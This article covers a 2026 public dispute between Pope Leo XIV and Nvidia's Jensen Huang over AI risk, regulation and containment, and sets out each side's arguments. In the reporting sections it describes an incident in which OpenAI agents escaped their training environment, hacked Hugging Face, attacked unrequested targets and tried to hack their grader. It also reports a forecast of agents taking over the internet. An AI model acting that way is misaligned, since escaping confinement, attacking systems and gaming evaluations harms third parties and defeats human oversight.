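# Jensen Huang's reply to Pope Leo XIV on AI safety

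## The pope's criticism and Huang's answer

In autumn 2026, Pope Leo XIV and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed publicly about AI safety. On 28 September the pope told reporters that the world should take experts' fears about AI seriously. He also said that Huang was offering new safety technology while opposing limits and government regulation. Huang answered on 14 October in an interview with the business magazine *Fortune*. He praised the pope's questions, defended his company's work on safety and said that "we all care about the same thing".

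Leo, the first pope from the United States, had been in office for sixteen months when he spoke. Within days of his election he had identified AI as one of the biggest challenges to humanity, as Nicole Winfield of the Associated Press (AP) recalled in ABC News' *Contradicting Trump, Pope Leo says artificial intelligence safety concerns not 'fake news'* (2026). AI and the human person were the subject of his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, a formal teaching letter from a pope to the Catholic Church and often to the wider public. Leo signed it on 15 May 2026, according to PBS's *Pope Leo warns AI should be disarmed in manifesto on potential dangers*, and presented it ten days later, according to The Catholic Weekly's *Pope Leo XIV tells Vatican press conference AI must be disarmed* (2026). Christopher Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, took part in the launch.

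Huang co-founded Nvidia, the world's largest chipmaker according to *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says we should go "as fast as we can"* (CBS News, 2026). The company sells the processors on which other firms train and run AI models. The French developer Mistral, for example, trained its Large 4 model on 4,000 of them. Mistral makes open-weight models, which means it publishes their trained parameters so that anyone can run or change them. Such models are cheaper for the companies that build on them, but the money for hardware still goes to Nvidia, as Nolan (2026) noted in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang wants 'no incidents' of AI cybersecurity*. Huang therefore has a commercial interest in how much AI the world builds, whichever companies build it.

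### The argument over AI fears in September 2026

When the pope spoke, Americans had been arguing for some weeks over whether AI poses an existential risk, meaning that it could kill everyone or permanently end human control of the future. Some of the starkest warnings came from the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI will cause human extinction within ten years at more than 10 per cent, according to The Tablet's *Aboard Papal Plane From France, Pope Leo XIV Speaks on AI* (2026).

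Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a narrower warning with a shorter timeline. He said that within six to twelve months, AI could be capable of leading a swarm of AI agents that could take over the internet. AI agents are systems that carry out tasks by taking actions themselves, such as running programs or using websites. Amodei was forecasting what AI could do, and a person could accept his forecast without accepting Hubinger's estimate of the odds of extinction, or vice versa.

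ABC News reported that Anthropic and several other large AI companies also called for a slowdown, which means deliberately developing AI more slowly so that safety work can catch up. A pause would stop development temporarily.

President Donald Trump rejected the warnings. On 14 September he telephoned Huang, who was on stage at the All-In conference in Los Angeles and let the audience listen. Trump called the dangers of AI a "hoax" and blamed efforts to slow development on political motives or a Chinese scheme, as The Straits Times reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks* (2026). He also said that robots would not take over, according to Sky TG24's *Trump telefona al ceo di Nvidia Huang durante un evento sulla AI* (2026). Huang's own remarks were milder. An Anthropic researcher had recently resigned, and Huang acknowledged the courage of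 an Anthropic whistleblower, but said that the panic was presenting people with a false choice.

Trump repeated the word "hoax" the following week before the United Nations General Assembly. He attacked the warnings in a string of posts on Truth Social and spoke of a "conspiracy" by his political opponents. A White House official later told Axios that the president meant Democrats were using worries about AI to score points before the midterm elections, as Constantin (2026) relayed in *'I don't think that that is fake news'*. That narrower charge concerns the Democrats' motives and could be true even if the dangers were real. But Trump's own remarks, as reporters gave them, applied the word to both the dangers and the fear of them.

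Trump hosted the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in Washington in the same week as the UN speech. Xi said that AI must remain "always under human control", and Trump dismissed calls for regulation. The two governments nevertheless agreed to explore a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Soon after the meeting, a journalist asked the pope about the United States and China.

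Huang's position was closer to the president's than to the labs'. In CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"* (2026), he called predictions of humanity's destruction within a few years irresponsible and unscientific. Hong's *'They must be doing it for ulterior reasons'* (2026) takes its headline from his remark about AI leaders who spread such stories. On 24 September he dismissed existential fears as a "distraction", as Ruberry (2026) reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as 'distraction'*.

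### The press conference of 28 September

Leo took questions from the more than 80 journalists on his flight from Metz to Rome on Monday 28 September, at the end of a four-day visit to France. In the 23-minute session, reporters asked about AI, sexual abuse by clergy, the far right in Europe and the new French law on assisted dying, among other subjects. Leo said he would begin in English. The Holy See's *Viaggio Apostolico in Francia* (2026) gives his words in Italian translation, so the agency reporters' English is closer to what he said. Reuters, the AP and OSV News, a Catholic news agency, agree on the main sentences almost to the word, which would be unlikely if each had translated him separately.

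Leo was asked what the United States and China in particular should do to keep AI from posing catastrophic risks. He named neither country in his reply. He began by saying that he was not in "panic mode" and added, "I sleep at night." *Pope Leo XIV says he's not losing sleep over AI apocalypse fears* (Mares, 2026), the OSV News report, takes its title from that line. The pope then said that the concerns of many AI specialists "should be taken seriously". He did not think they were "fake news, as some have said", spread for financial or some other kind of benefit.

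Most reporters took this as a rebuke of Trump, and the timing supports that reading. The end of the sentence, which rejects the idea that experts raise the alarm for gain, fits Huang just as well. A week earlier, he had accused AI leaders of having ulterior motives for their warnings. Leo did not say whom he meant by "some", and nothing in the reports shows that he had seen Huang's interview.

The pope then turned to Huang, without naming him. He had read that day that "the head of Nvidia" claimed to have "found some way of inserting into AI certain guardrails". "He's the same one, however," the pope added, "that says there should be no limits placed and no government regulation." A few hours earlier, Nvidia had announced its Open Agent Safety Platform, a set of software and hardware for containing and monitoring AI agents.

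The pope's entire criticism of Huang is in these two sentences, which contain less than some of the coverage suggests. Leo put two facts about Huang side by side, and his listeners could draw at least two conclusions from them. He did not say that the software would fail. One conclusion is that a businessman who opposes outside rules has a motive to offer his own product instead, so people should be slow to accept it as enough. The other is that Huang is inconsistent, because if AI needs guardrails, it is hard to see why nobody should require them. Huang would need to answer these two objections separately.

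Reporters described the pope's remark differently. Reuters, in The Straits Times' *Pope Leo says concerns about AI doom are not 'fake news'* (2026), wrote that Leo "expressed scepticism" about the announcement, which is a fair description of "claims" followed by "however". Winfield of the AP wrote only that the pope had noted Nvidia's past resistance to outside regulation, leaving Huang out of the remark. Two weeks later, *Fortune* described the pope as "saying he was skeptical" because of Huang's views on regulation. *Fortune* thus attributed a statement of skepticism to the pope himself, while Reuters had only described his manner.

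The word "guardrails" caused some of the confusion. It can mean technical restrictions on what an AI system may do, such as software that stops an agent from opening certain files, or legal restrictions, such as a statute that forbids a company to release a dangerous model. Leo used it for the technical kind and said "limits" and "regulation" for what Huang opposed. The Reuters report used "guardrails" for both. It described the pope as criticising technology executives who wanted no guardrails, and a few lines later it described one of those executives as announcing guardrails. A person can favour technical guardrails and oppose legal ones, so Huang's position is not contradictory on its face, though a quick reading of the report might suggest that it is. The pope and Huang disagree about whether that combination is wise.

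Leo used the rest of his answer to appeal for talks. "This is a problem," he said, and one that people needed to "sit down and talk about". In Mares's account, the sentence comes straight after the remark on Nvidia, so "this" may refer to the mismatch between Huang's product and his politics, or to the danger of AI in general. Leo wanted political leaders, AI leaders, social organisations and associations to look together at what was already happening and at "what could be down the road". He added that saying it will not happen and closing one's eyes was probably not the most responsible course.

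He mentioned that the Vatican had set up a commission on AI and that many people had been in touch since the encyclical appeared. The purpose of all this, in the words The Tablet printed, was to make sure that AI never reaches a point where it could "destroy humanity or remove humanity from the conversation". The first half of that phrase refers to extinction. The second is vaguer, but it suggests people losing their say over what happens, which the experts also count as existential risk.

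Trump was already scheduled to meet technology executives at the White House the next day. Reuters' sources expected Huang, Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Greg Brockman of OpenAI to attend, along with Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives. Johnson said the talks would seek a balance between innovation and oversight. The expected guests were politicians and company heads, while the pope's list had also included social organisations and associations.

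### Huang's answer of 14 October

Jeremy Kahn and Beatrice Nolan of *Fortune* interviewed Huang in London on Wednesday 14 October, during a European tour that had begun in Paris the day before. They wrote two articles from the interview. Kahn (2026), *Nvidia's Jensen Huang responds to Pope Leo's AI safety criticism*, contains his reply to the pope, which is a few quoted sentences linked by the journalists' own text.

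Huang began by saying that the pope was "asking all the right questions" and "thinking about all the right issues". This reads more naturally as courtesy than as a change of mind. Leo's main point on the plane had been that fears of catastrophe deserve serious attention, and agreeing would have been a large concession from Huang, who had spent the second half of September calling such fears irresponsible and a distraction. Huang did not say which questions he meant, and in the same interview he told the two journalists that AI was "completely in our control" and that people who expect it to end civilisation "really ought to stop working on it". The praise also fits the Nvidia remark poorly, because that remark was an assertion about Huang, not a question.

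Huang then said, "I'm looking forward to seeing them," but it is unclear what "them" refers to. The only nouns before it in the quotation are the questions and the issues, and "seeing" an issue would be an odd phrase. Huang could have meant written questions he expected to receive, or people at the Vatican, which would imply a planned visit. He may also have misspoken, or the journalists may have cut a longer answer. Kahn printed the sentence without comment, and the tour stops *Fortune* listed were Paris, London and Berlin, not Rome. The sentence is too unclear to count as evidence that Huang and the pope had arranged to meet.

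Huang then said of the pope's remark, "I'm not exactly sure what was intended." Leo had not stated his conclusion, and a listener might fairly wonder whether he doubted the software, Huang's motives or Huang's consistency. But Leo had clearly attributed to Huang the view that there should be no limits and no government regulation, and Huang could have said whether he held that view without knowing what Leo meant to conclude from it.

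Instead he turned to Nvidia's record. He said few were doing as much to advance AI safety in a way that helps the whole industry. He pointed to the company's open-source safety technology, its efforts on auditing, governance and standards, and a framework that the article describes, unclearly, as one for improving the quality of companies. "We are doing as much as we can," he said, and the work was "going to dramatically help". It is easy to check that Nvidia publishes safety tools, but Huang gave no comparison with other companies to support his claim that few do as much. His claim that the tools will help dramatically is a forecast, and the newest of them was sixteen days old.

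Huang came closest to the pope's subject when he mentioned auditing, governance and standards. He did not say whether he wanted governments to require all three by law and punish companies that fall short, or companies to adopt them voluntarily. Companies that adopt them voluntarily may then argue that a law is unnecessary.

In his fifth and most substantial statement, Huang said that "we can always talk about hypothetical incidents that have not happened," but that an engineer should develop technology and practices for the incidents that have. He argued that Nvidia's tools would have helped in those. As Nolan's article explains, a click on a website in the early years of the consumer internet could infect a computer with a virus, so browser makers began running each site in isolation from the rest of the machine. Huang wants the same for AI agents. This is called containment, and it means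 running an agent in a closed environment where it can reach only the files, tools and networks that people have allowed. Huang thinks stronger containment and monitoring would have prevented every incident so far, including a break-in that *Fortune* reported in July. In that incident, a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from the closed environment where the company was training them and hacked Hugging Face's website.

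Here Huang addressed the substance of the pope's criticism, whether or not he intended to. Leo had asked leaders to consider incidents that could happen but have not happened yet, while the engineer Huang described starts from what has already gone wrong. That approach has an advantage, since engineers can study a failure that has occurred and test a fix against it. But it offers little to someone worried about a first failure too large to recover from, which was the worry the journalist on the plane had raised with the pope.

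Huang finished with the line that *Fortune* used for its headline. He said everyone cares about the same thing, "an optimistic future" in which AI does great good and people develop it with responsibility, safety and accountability. Hardly anyone would reject that aim, and people can support accountability whether or not they want a law, so the aim cannot settle a dispute about means.

Huang does not mention regulation in any of the quoted sentences, even though the article sets out the pope's criticism a few lines before his answer. He does not deny that he opposes all limits, defend his opposition, or say which rules he would accept and which he would reject. Kahn and Nolan chose which sentences to publish and did not print the exact words of their question, so Huang may have said more than they printed or been asked a vaguer question than the article implies. In the published reply, he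 defends Nvidia's work on safety, which the pope had not directly attacked, but does not dispute the description of his politics, which was the point of the pope's remark.

The article also misdates Huang's CBS interview. It places the interview "earlier this month", meaning October, but CBS broadcast it on Sunday 20 September. *There's a '0% chance' AI will end the world by 2030* (Hussein, 2026), a *New York Post* article of that date, described it as airing that Sunday, and Hong wrote about it for *Fortune* itself the next day. The writer may have followed too closely the Reuters report of 28 September, which correctly said "this month". The error makes it seem that Huang went on television to call the fears overblown after hearing the pope's appeal, when the pope actually spoke eight days after the broadcast.

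### Reception and later contact

News coverage up to early December 2026 appears to report no reply from the Vatican to Huang and no meeting between him and the pope, though a letter or private conversation could easily have gone unreported. The pope wanted AI leaders to meet with governments and social organisations, a group broad enough to include Huang, but no report describes a personal invitation. By contrast, an Anthropic co-founder had stood beside Leo in May, and the company had since asked for the kind of slowdown that, as ABC News noted, the encyclical recommends.

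Editors mostly treated the press conference as a quarrel between the pope and the president. The phrase "contradicting Trump" appeared in the AP headline about Leo and in the web address of Euronews' *Pope Leo XIV calls for additional international AI safety guardrails* (2026). This was the obvious angle because the two men had already clashed over the war in Iran and over migration. Constantin's article for the technology site The Next Web was an exception. It named Huang in the headline and had a section on "the same one". Huang's reply was then reported under a headline about common ground, and the sentence about regulation, a side matter in most of the September reports, again went unanswered.

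Huang may no longer speak for Nvidia. *Il trono dei chip è vuoto*, an article in the Italian Catholic weekly *Famiglia Cristiana* that was online by 13 November, reported that he had resigned and that Colette Kress had become interim chief executive. This account comes from a single outlet and needs confirmation. If it is correct, Huang left the post within about a month of the *Fortune* interview, and the pope's question about who should set limits on AI is now for his successor to answer.

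## The pope's case for slower, regulated AI

Leo XIV gave his reasons in *Magnifica Humanitas*, four months before the flight from Metz, and applied them in speeches over the following summer. He signed the encyclical on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Pope Leo XIII's letter on the condition of industrial workers, according to the Holy See Press Office's *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter "Magnifica Humanitas" of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). The date hints at his argument, which treats AI much as Leo XIII treated the factory.

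### The precedent of *Rerum Novarum*

In 1891 employers in much of the industrial world could set hours and wages with little interference. Leo XIII defended private property and rejected socialism, but he did not think a worker's consent was enough to make a wage fair. He wrote in no. 45 that a man who takes bad terms because he fears something worse is a victim of force, so pay must be enough for a frugal worker to live on. He told employers not to treat workers as bondsmen (no. 20), and he wanted children kept out of factories until their bodies and minds had developed enough (no. 42).

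Leo XIII also gave the state duties. Under no. 36, public authority must step in when the general interest or a particular class "suffers, or is threatened with harm" that nothing else can prevent. He wrote that the law should go no further than the remedy requires, but he did not expect governments to wait until the harm had happened.

Leo XIV chose his name partly because of Leo XIII's letter Rerum Novarum. Two days after his election in May 2025, he told the cardinals that the world was going through another industrial revolution, and that AI posed new challenges to human dignity, justice and labour. The comparison works best for jobs and the balance of power between owners and everyone else. New machines give their owners an advantage that workers cannot win back by bargaining individually, and the owners' goodwill is a poor substitute for law. The comparison works less well for catastrophic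 risk, because Leo XIII was writing about existing factories and their workers, while much of the dispute over frontier AI concerns systems that nobody has built yet.

### Human dignity and the choice of Babel

*Magnifica Humanitas* starts from human dignity. In Catholic teaching, every person has the same worth, which comes from God and does not depend on what the person can do. AI keeps overtaking people at particular tasks, but for Leo this does not lower their worth or change what society owes them.

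He returned to this theme on 25 September, three days before the press conference, at the Paris headquarters of UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency. He told diplomats, academics and youth delegates that people were discarding dignity for the sake of efficiency and productivity (Arocho Esteves, 2026, *At UNESCO, pope laments paradox of celebrating AI while human dignity 'discarded'*). He also argued that AI can correlate data but cannot answer the question of what life means (Stanciuc, 2026, *Pope Leo at UNESCO*).

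By that last claim, Leo presumably means that a person still has to live by an answer about the meaning of life, even though a chatbot can already write a fluent essay on it. He is not forecasting what models will be able to do. His complaint about efficiency is easier to test, by looking at how employers and public offices score people and whether AI has made them more likely to discard someone for a low score.

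In nos. 7–10 of the encyclical, Leo presents the future as a choice between two building projects. One is Babel, where, in the book of Genesis, people try to build a tower that reaches heaven and God scatters them by confusing their language. In an August 2026 address to Catholic politicians, *To Participants in the Meeting of the International Catholic Legislators Network* (Leo XIV, 2026), Leo summarised the comparison by saying that in a new Babel "power, efficiency and control obscure the face of the human person". The other project is a city that people share with God, where technology serves everyone's "integral development", a Catholic term for growth in every part of life, moral and spiritual as well as economic.

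Readers can learn more from the image about the builders' motives than about their machines. The same language model could belong in either city, depending on who controls it and what they use it for. Leo's test is whether a technology helps people become more fraternal and responsible. A legislator would struggle to turn that into a rule a court could apply, and a developer could sincerely believe that almost any product passes.

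### Disarming AI

Leo also uses the encyclical to urge the world to "disarm" AI, as the United States Conference of Catholic Bishops reports in *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* (2026). He had used the word broadly before. On the evening of his election he wished the crowd in St Peter's Square an "unarmed and disarming" peace, and a few days later he asked journalists to disarm their words, meaning that they should give up aggressive speech. Disarming AI therefore includes keeping it out of weapons, but probably also means ending any use of AI to overpower people. Euronews' *Pope: AI must serve humans, not become a tool of domination* (2026) quotes his warning at UNESCO that AI must not become "an instrument of domination and injustice".

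War is the clearest case. In the encyclical, Leo insists on accountability for decisions to kill. He had already warned in his message for the World Day of Peace on 1 January 2026 that political and military leaders were shedding responsibility as they delegated decisions over life and death to machines. The reasoning is roughly that someone must be able to answer for a killing, and a machine cannot. If a commander simply defers to the machine's output, the commander has not really decided either, so nobody is responsible. Pope Francis had drawn the practical conclusion at the G7 summit in June 2024, when he said that no machine should ever choose to take a human life.

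Accountability in Leo's sense requires that an officer who approves a strike has the time and information to refuse it. A rule that a human must approve each strike would not be enough, because an officer who approves a long list of targets at a few seconds each is formally responsible but has had no chance to judge them.

Leo XIV sees a quieter kind of domination outside war. He gave the legislators three examples, citing nos. 95, 150 and 171 of the encyclical: algorithms that decide who is seen and who stays invisible, digital platforms that shape public debate without accountability, and companies that put the optimisation of their systems above the dignity of their workers. He also objected to economic models that make family life precarious. He objects to owners taking the gains of a more efficient system while workers and families suffer the harm. He does not condemn profit as such,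 and Leo XIII had defended private property.

He applied the same reasoning to countries. Poorer nations increasingly rely on wealthier ones for their technology, and he warned that innovation could become a means of "ideological or economic colonialism" (nos. 178–179). A government that runs its schools and hospitals on a foreign company's model depends on that company's prices and terms, and to some extent on the values its engineers trained into the model. Open-weight models would ease part of this dependence, though the country would still have to buy the chips.

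All these complaints concern things that companies and governments already do with AI, so this part of Leo's case for regulation does not depend on the forecasts of extinction that Huang dismisses.

### What Leo asks of governments and developers

Leo's most specific demands are in nos. 106 and 107, which he quoted to the legislators in August. In no. 106 he calls for strong laws, "independent oversight", users who understand the technology, and politicians who do not leave the job to others. In no. 107 he wants the ethical frameworks involved in AI to meet "shared standards of social justice".

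Leo XIV said good legislation should protect users from exploitation, preserve their privacy, ensure transparency in the use of new technologies and guarantee that those technologies strengthen democratic institutions. It should also encourage scientific and technological creativity. Oversight can work at local, national and international levels, which fits the Catholic principle of subsidiarity. That principle, which he cited in the same speech, holds that a higher authority should leave to a lower one whatever the lower one can do well. A town could supervise the software in its schools, for instance, while a danger that crosses borders would need an international body.

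Developers would have to be open about how their systems work and let outsiders examine the values built into them. Leo wants oversight to ensure that no single ideology or interest dictates those values. Several AI companies already publish documents describing how they want their models to behave. Publication makes open discussion possible, but it does not create a shared standard, because each company writes its document alone and can change it at any time.

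The word "independent" in no. 106 applies most clearly to Huang. Nvidia can sell software that restricts what an AI agent does, and a regulator might welcome it, but a company cannot be its own independent overseer, however good its product is. This helps explain Leo's remark on the plane about a man who offers guardrails and opposes regulation. Leo had already written that AI needs law and outside supervision, which technical safeguards do not provide.

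In the August address, the pope did not say whether developers should need a licence to release a powerful model, which systems are dangerous enough to require an inspection, or what penalty a company should face for refusing one. Two governments could both accept nos. 106 and 107 and pass very different laws. One might require only that companies label AI-generated text and protect personal data, while the other might forbid the release of any frontier model that an outside laboratory had not tested.

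### A slowdown or a pause

Journalists have described Leo's view on the pace of AI in different ways. On 16 September, while Americans were arguing over the frontier labs' request for a slowdown, the Jesuit magazine *America* published Wysocki's *What Pope Leo has said about an 'A.I. pause'* (2026). According to its summary, Leo had been talking about a pause "long before this recent pandemonium". The AP's report on the press conference said the encyclical recommended a slowdown.

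A slowdown is a different policy from a pause, which requires someone to decide when work may start again. A person could support a slowdown but think a pause unwise or impossible to enforce.

Leo's speech to the legislators fits a slowdown better than a pause. He told them that their task was "not to hinder innovation but to guide it wisely", which suggests that he did not want them to halt it. Guiding it could still mean a slower pace, because independent overseers can only examine a system if its developer waits for them, and legislators need months or years to write the rules the overseers apply. On the plane, he asked leaders to sit down and talk about the dangers. These statements do not support a word as strong as "pause", which *America* put in quotation marks.

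The difference matters for judging Huang's reply, because an argument that nobody could stop AI development worldwide would count against a pause but not against most of what Leo asks for. However, Leo doesn't say how slow development should be, which capabilities should trigger a delay, or what test would end one.

### The Vatican's AI commission

The commission that Leo mentioned on the plane is the Interdicasterial Commission on Artificial Intelligence. A dicastery is a department of the Vatican's central administration. Leo approved the commission in a rescript (a written papal decision) dated 12 May 2026, which the Vatican released four days later (de Carvalho, 2026, *Pope approves creation of interdicasterial commission on artificial intelligence*). The stated reasons were the recent acceleration in AI use, its possible effects on individuals and humanity as a whole, and the Church's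 concern for human dignity (Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development, *Pope Leo XIV: Interdicasterial Commission on Artificial Intelligence*).

Seven dicasteries and academies take part in the commission to coordinate the Church's response to AI (Esparza, 2026, *Pope Leo XIV creates new AI commission*). They include the dicasteries for the Doctrine of the Faith and for Communication (Statement, 2026, *Pope Creates Vatican Commission on Artificial Intelligence*). Cardinal Michael Czerny, who signed the rescript, heads the dicastery for human development, which runs the commission's work in its first year. Because its members are Vatican bodies, the commission is not the meeting of politicians, AI leaders and social organisations that Leo called for on the plane. It could help the Church prepare for such a meeting, but it has no authority over any AI company.

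Vatican City, the state that the pope rules, has a separate commission on AI. Its five members come from the legal, telecommunications and security offices, and they draft laws and regulations on the use of AI in the state, according to Vatican City State's *Appointment of members of the Commission on Artificial Intelligence*. They work under guidelines that took effect on 1 January 2025, before Leo's election.

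### Technical competence and enforcement

One objection to Leo's case is that a pope has no technical competence. Leo's 1977 mathematics degree does not qualify him to judge a frontier model. At the launch, the Church replied that it brings "a wisdom concerning the human", as the USCCB reported, which is a claim to a different kind of knowledge. An engineer is no better placed than a bishop to answer whether an officer should be able to blame a machine for a killing, or whether a company should write its own rules.

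The Church also says it has listened to people with expertise in AI. For nearly a decade, Church leaders have met executives from Google, LinkedIn and other Silicon Valley firms in talks called the Minerva Dialogues. In a July 2026 message to the AI for Good summit in Geneva, Leo said that *Magnifica Humanitas* had grown out of listening to people who work with AI, according to The Good Newsroom's *Pope Leo XIV on AI* (2026). At the document's launch, he thanked Christopher Olah of Anthropic and accepted what he called Olah's invitation "to walk together, to listen and to speak" (*Address of the Holy Father Leo XIV*, 2026).

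Listening to experts helps less where they disagree. Huang and Hubinger give opposite answers on how likely AI is to escape human control, which is at least partly a technical question, and Leo cannot settle it by appealing to human dignity. On the plane he made a more modest claim, that the concerns of many specialists deserve to be taken seriously. A layman can reasonably hold that without knowing which side is right, as long as he thinks the worried specialists are competent and sincere and the harm they describe would be very large.

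The other objection is that a call for dialogue proposes nothing enforceable. This is fair to say of the press conference, where Leo did not specify who should convene the talks, what they should produce or what would happen if a company stayed away. It is less fair to the encyclical, which calls for legal frameworks and independent oversight. States can enforce both, and in August he took the demand to legislators, who can vote for them. A pope cannot pass a law for California or China, so persuading legislators is about the most he can do.

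*Rerum Novarum* shows that such persuasion can work. Leo XIII could not force factory owners to pay a living wage, but the American priest John A. Ryan built on the encyclical in his book *A Living Wage* (1906), and in 1913 he helped draft a minimum-wage law for Minnesota. That was twenty-two years after the encyclical, far longer than the six to twelve months allowed in Amodei's warning of September 2026.

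## Huang's case for building AI quickly

Huang made his case across podcasts, conference talks and interviews between December 2025 and October 2026. It rests on five premises, all of which he stated within three weeks of the pope's press conference.

1. Engineers can control AI. On 14 October Huang told *Fortune* that the technology was "completely in our control", as Nolan reported.
2. Predictions of catastrophe are not science. On 23 September he called one such estimate "not grounded on science", according to Scribner (2026), in *Enough predictions*.
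3. Companies can be fast and safe at once. They should go "as fast as we can, but not faster than we should", he told CBS News in an interview that the network began releasing on 18 September. Hong (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil*, gives the full sentence.
4. Frightening the public does harm. "Those predictions are hurtful," he said on 23 September.
5. The industry should tolerate no cyber incident caused by AI. "We should not accept any of them," he said on 14 October.

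Huang concludes that companies should keep building quickly and make AI safer as they go. He thinks they can do so without new laws.

### Control as an engineering problem

Huang explained the first premise at Dreamforce, the annual conference of the software company Salesforce, in San Francisco on 15 September. Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive, asked him about the dispute over pace and safety. Huang called safety crucial but described it as an engineering problem, according to a Central News Agency report in Newtalk's *AI發展太快？* (2026). He said the industry must make its test environments safe and test its products.

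"Completely in our control" could mean that people decide whether to build an AI system and whether to switch it on, which is true of any machine. It could also mean that a running system will stay within the limits people set, but in July OpenAI's agents did not. Huang responds that stronger containment would have held them. He is therefore best read as claiming that people can control AI if they do the engineering, which is weaker than claiming that they control it now. When Nvidia announced its safety platform on 28 September, he said that AI's potential "will only be realized if we solve AI safety". That implies that nobody has solved it yet, which is hard to reconcile with his use of "completely" sixteen days later.

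Huang also believes that AI becomes safer as it becomes more capable. He made this argument to the podcaster Joe Rogan in December 2025, saying that developers were using new computing power to improve accuracy, among other things (Ticong, 2025, *AI Isn't Racing Toward Doom, Nvidia's CEO Tells Rogan*). At a G20 event in early September 2026, he compared AI to cars, which became safer as the technology advanced.

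This is a good argument about mistakes, since a model that misreads a contract or invents a fact will probably do so less often as it improves. But the agents in the July incident were competent hackers, and the problem was how they used that skill. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes how they attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the grader that scored their performance. Amodei fears a more capable swarm with a similar level of misalignment, meaning a similar gap between what the agents pursue and what their developers want. More capability makes that kind of failure worse, unless containment improves at least as fast as the agents' ability to break out.

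### The CBS interview

Jo Ling Kent interviewed Huang for CBS News, which released an excerpt on Friday 18 September, two days before the full broadcast. In his most quoted remark, Huang said of the year 2030, "There is 0% chance that's going to be the end of the world."

Huang's estimate of zero chance of extinction covers only the period through 2030. Hubinger's warning covered ten years, so a person could accept both figures by placing all the danger after 2030. Huang's estimate contradicts only people who see some chance of extinction within about four years.

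His view of later dates is harder to establish. On the *No Priors* podcast in January 2026, he said that "god AI" might exist someday, but on a "biblical or galactic scale", according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang claims that 'god AI' is a myth*. In July he told Axios (2026) that the idea of AI ending humanity was "complete nonsense", without giving a date. The January remark suggests that his confidence depends partly on his belief that the most powerful systems are very far off. Amodei disputes that timeline. He wrote in September that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI.

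Huang's complaint that catastrophe forecasts are unscientific has some merit. On *The Ezra Klein Show* on 23 September, Klein asked him about an estimate by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and Huang replied, "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific." Hinton had conceded much of this in August, when he told CNN that figures like his were a "wild guess" because there was too little evidence to calculate them. But the lack of evidence that undermines an estimate of 10 per cent also undermines an estimate of zero. Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, points out that the labs themselves do not use the number.

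In ordinary speech "0% chance" often means "not worth worrying about", and Huang may have meant only that. Even so, that judgement needs reasons. One reason he gave Klein was that the "track record" of AI doomers "is literally horrible". Anyone can check old forecasts about jobs, or about what AI would be able to do by a certain year, and a forecaster who keeps getting those wrong deserves less trust. Forecasts of extinction are different, because nobody would be left to record a correct one, and until an extinction happened, good and bad forecasters would have the same record.

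### Speed and safety together

Almost anyone could accept Huang's call to build AI "as fast as we can, but not faster than we should". Amodei, whom Huang was answering, wrote that building AI "too fast is reckless". They disagree about whether the industry is already moving too fast.

Amodei wrote that talk of slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He thinks today's models can, and that an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the risk. He wants companies to take enough time to make their models safe and to let outside evaluators confirm it, but he would not halt training.

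Huang would rather speed up safety work than slow AI development. "We must accelerate discovery at the frontier of AI safety," he said on 28 September. This would work if money and staff could improve safety as quickly as they improve capability. They probably can for some tasks, such as writing containment software, but other tasks take time whatever the budget. An evaluator who wants to know how agents behave over three months of use has to wait three months, and by then the developer may have replaced the model.

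Amodei and Huang appeared separately in the same Dreamforce keynote. Amodei asked the audience to imagine that their car company believed it had the best safety record, and that another carmaker had a safety incident, perhaps with its brakes. He said the responsible company looks at its own record first, then asks the rest of the industry to agree on higher standards. Huang came on later and told the audience to run as fast as they could (Stanciuc, 2026, *"We don't need any new laws," Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce*).

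Huang put a condition on speed. "If we're compromising safety, that can't happen," he told CBS, and he said the industry would never ship a product before it was ready. A rule about shipping would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from escaping in July, because they escaped before any release, but his remark about safe test environments does cover that case. Under his position, only the company decides when it is going too fast. A company in a race has a strong incentive to judge its product ready, which is why Amodei wants outside evaluators to have the same kind of access as employees, and why Leo asks for independent oversight.

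### The harm of frightening people

In the January podcast, Huang said that well-respected people had "done a lot of damage" with stories about the end of the world, TechSpot reported. He argued, in remarks quoted by PC Gamer, that when 90 per cent of the messaging is about doom, it discourages the investment in AI that would make the technology safer and more useful. In a May interview reported by Fortune (2026), he said it would be "hurtful" if warnings persuaded graduates not to become software engineers and the United States turned out to need more engineers than ever. In July he added that overreaction could slow the adoption of AI and weaken America's competitive edge.

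The example of the graduates concerns the fear of losing jobs to AI. A student who avoids software engineering for that reason may never have thought about extinction. If job forecasts have misled students, that is a reason to improve those forecasts, but it doesn't count against Hubinger's or Amodei's views on loss of control.

The effect on investment could also be positive or negative. People who fear rogue agents will pay for products that restrain them. Nvidia announced one sixteen days after Amodei's essay appeared, although its engineers must have started work well before. Hong notes that more security against rogue agents would also increase demand for chips.

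A frightening warning does more harm than good only if it is false or exaggerated. A true warning will also frighten some people, but it gives people time to prepare. Huang's argument about harm therefore depends on his argument that the predictions are baseless, and it adds little for anyone who doubts that they are.

### Whether Huang changed his view

Dina, writing for The Next Web on 19 September, argued that Huang had hardened his position within weeks. In this account, Huang had earlier declined to call AI fears a hoax and had said that companies should pause or pace their work if they felt out of control. He then told CBS that the risk was zero and that the industry should go as fast as it could, regardless of anyone else.

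Huang made the earlier remarks at the All-In Summit on 14 September, not in August as the headline states. The Straits Times gives the same date for his telephone call with Trump. CBS released its excerpt on 18 September.

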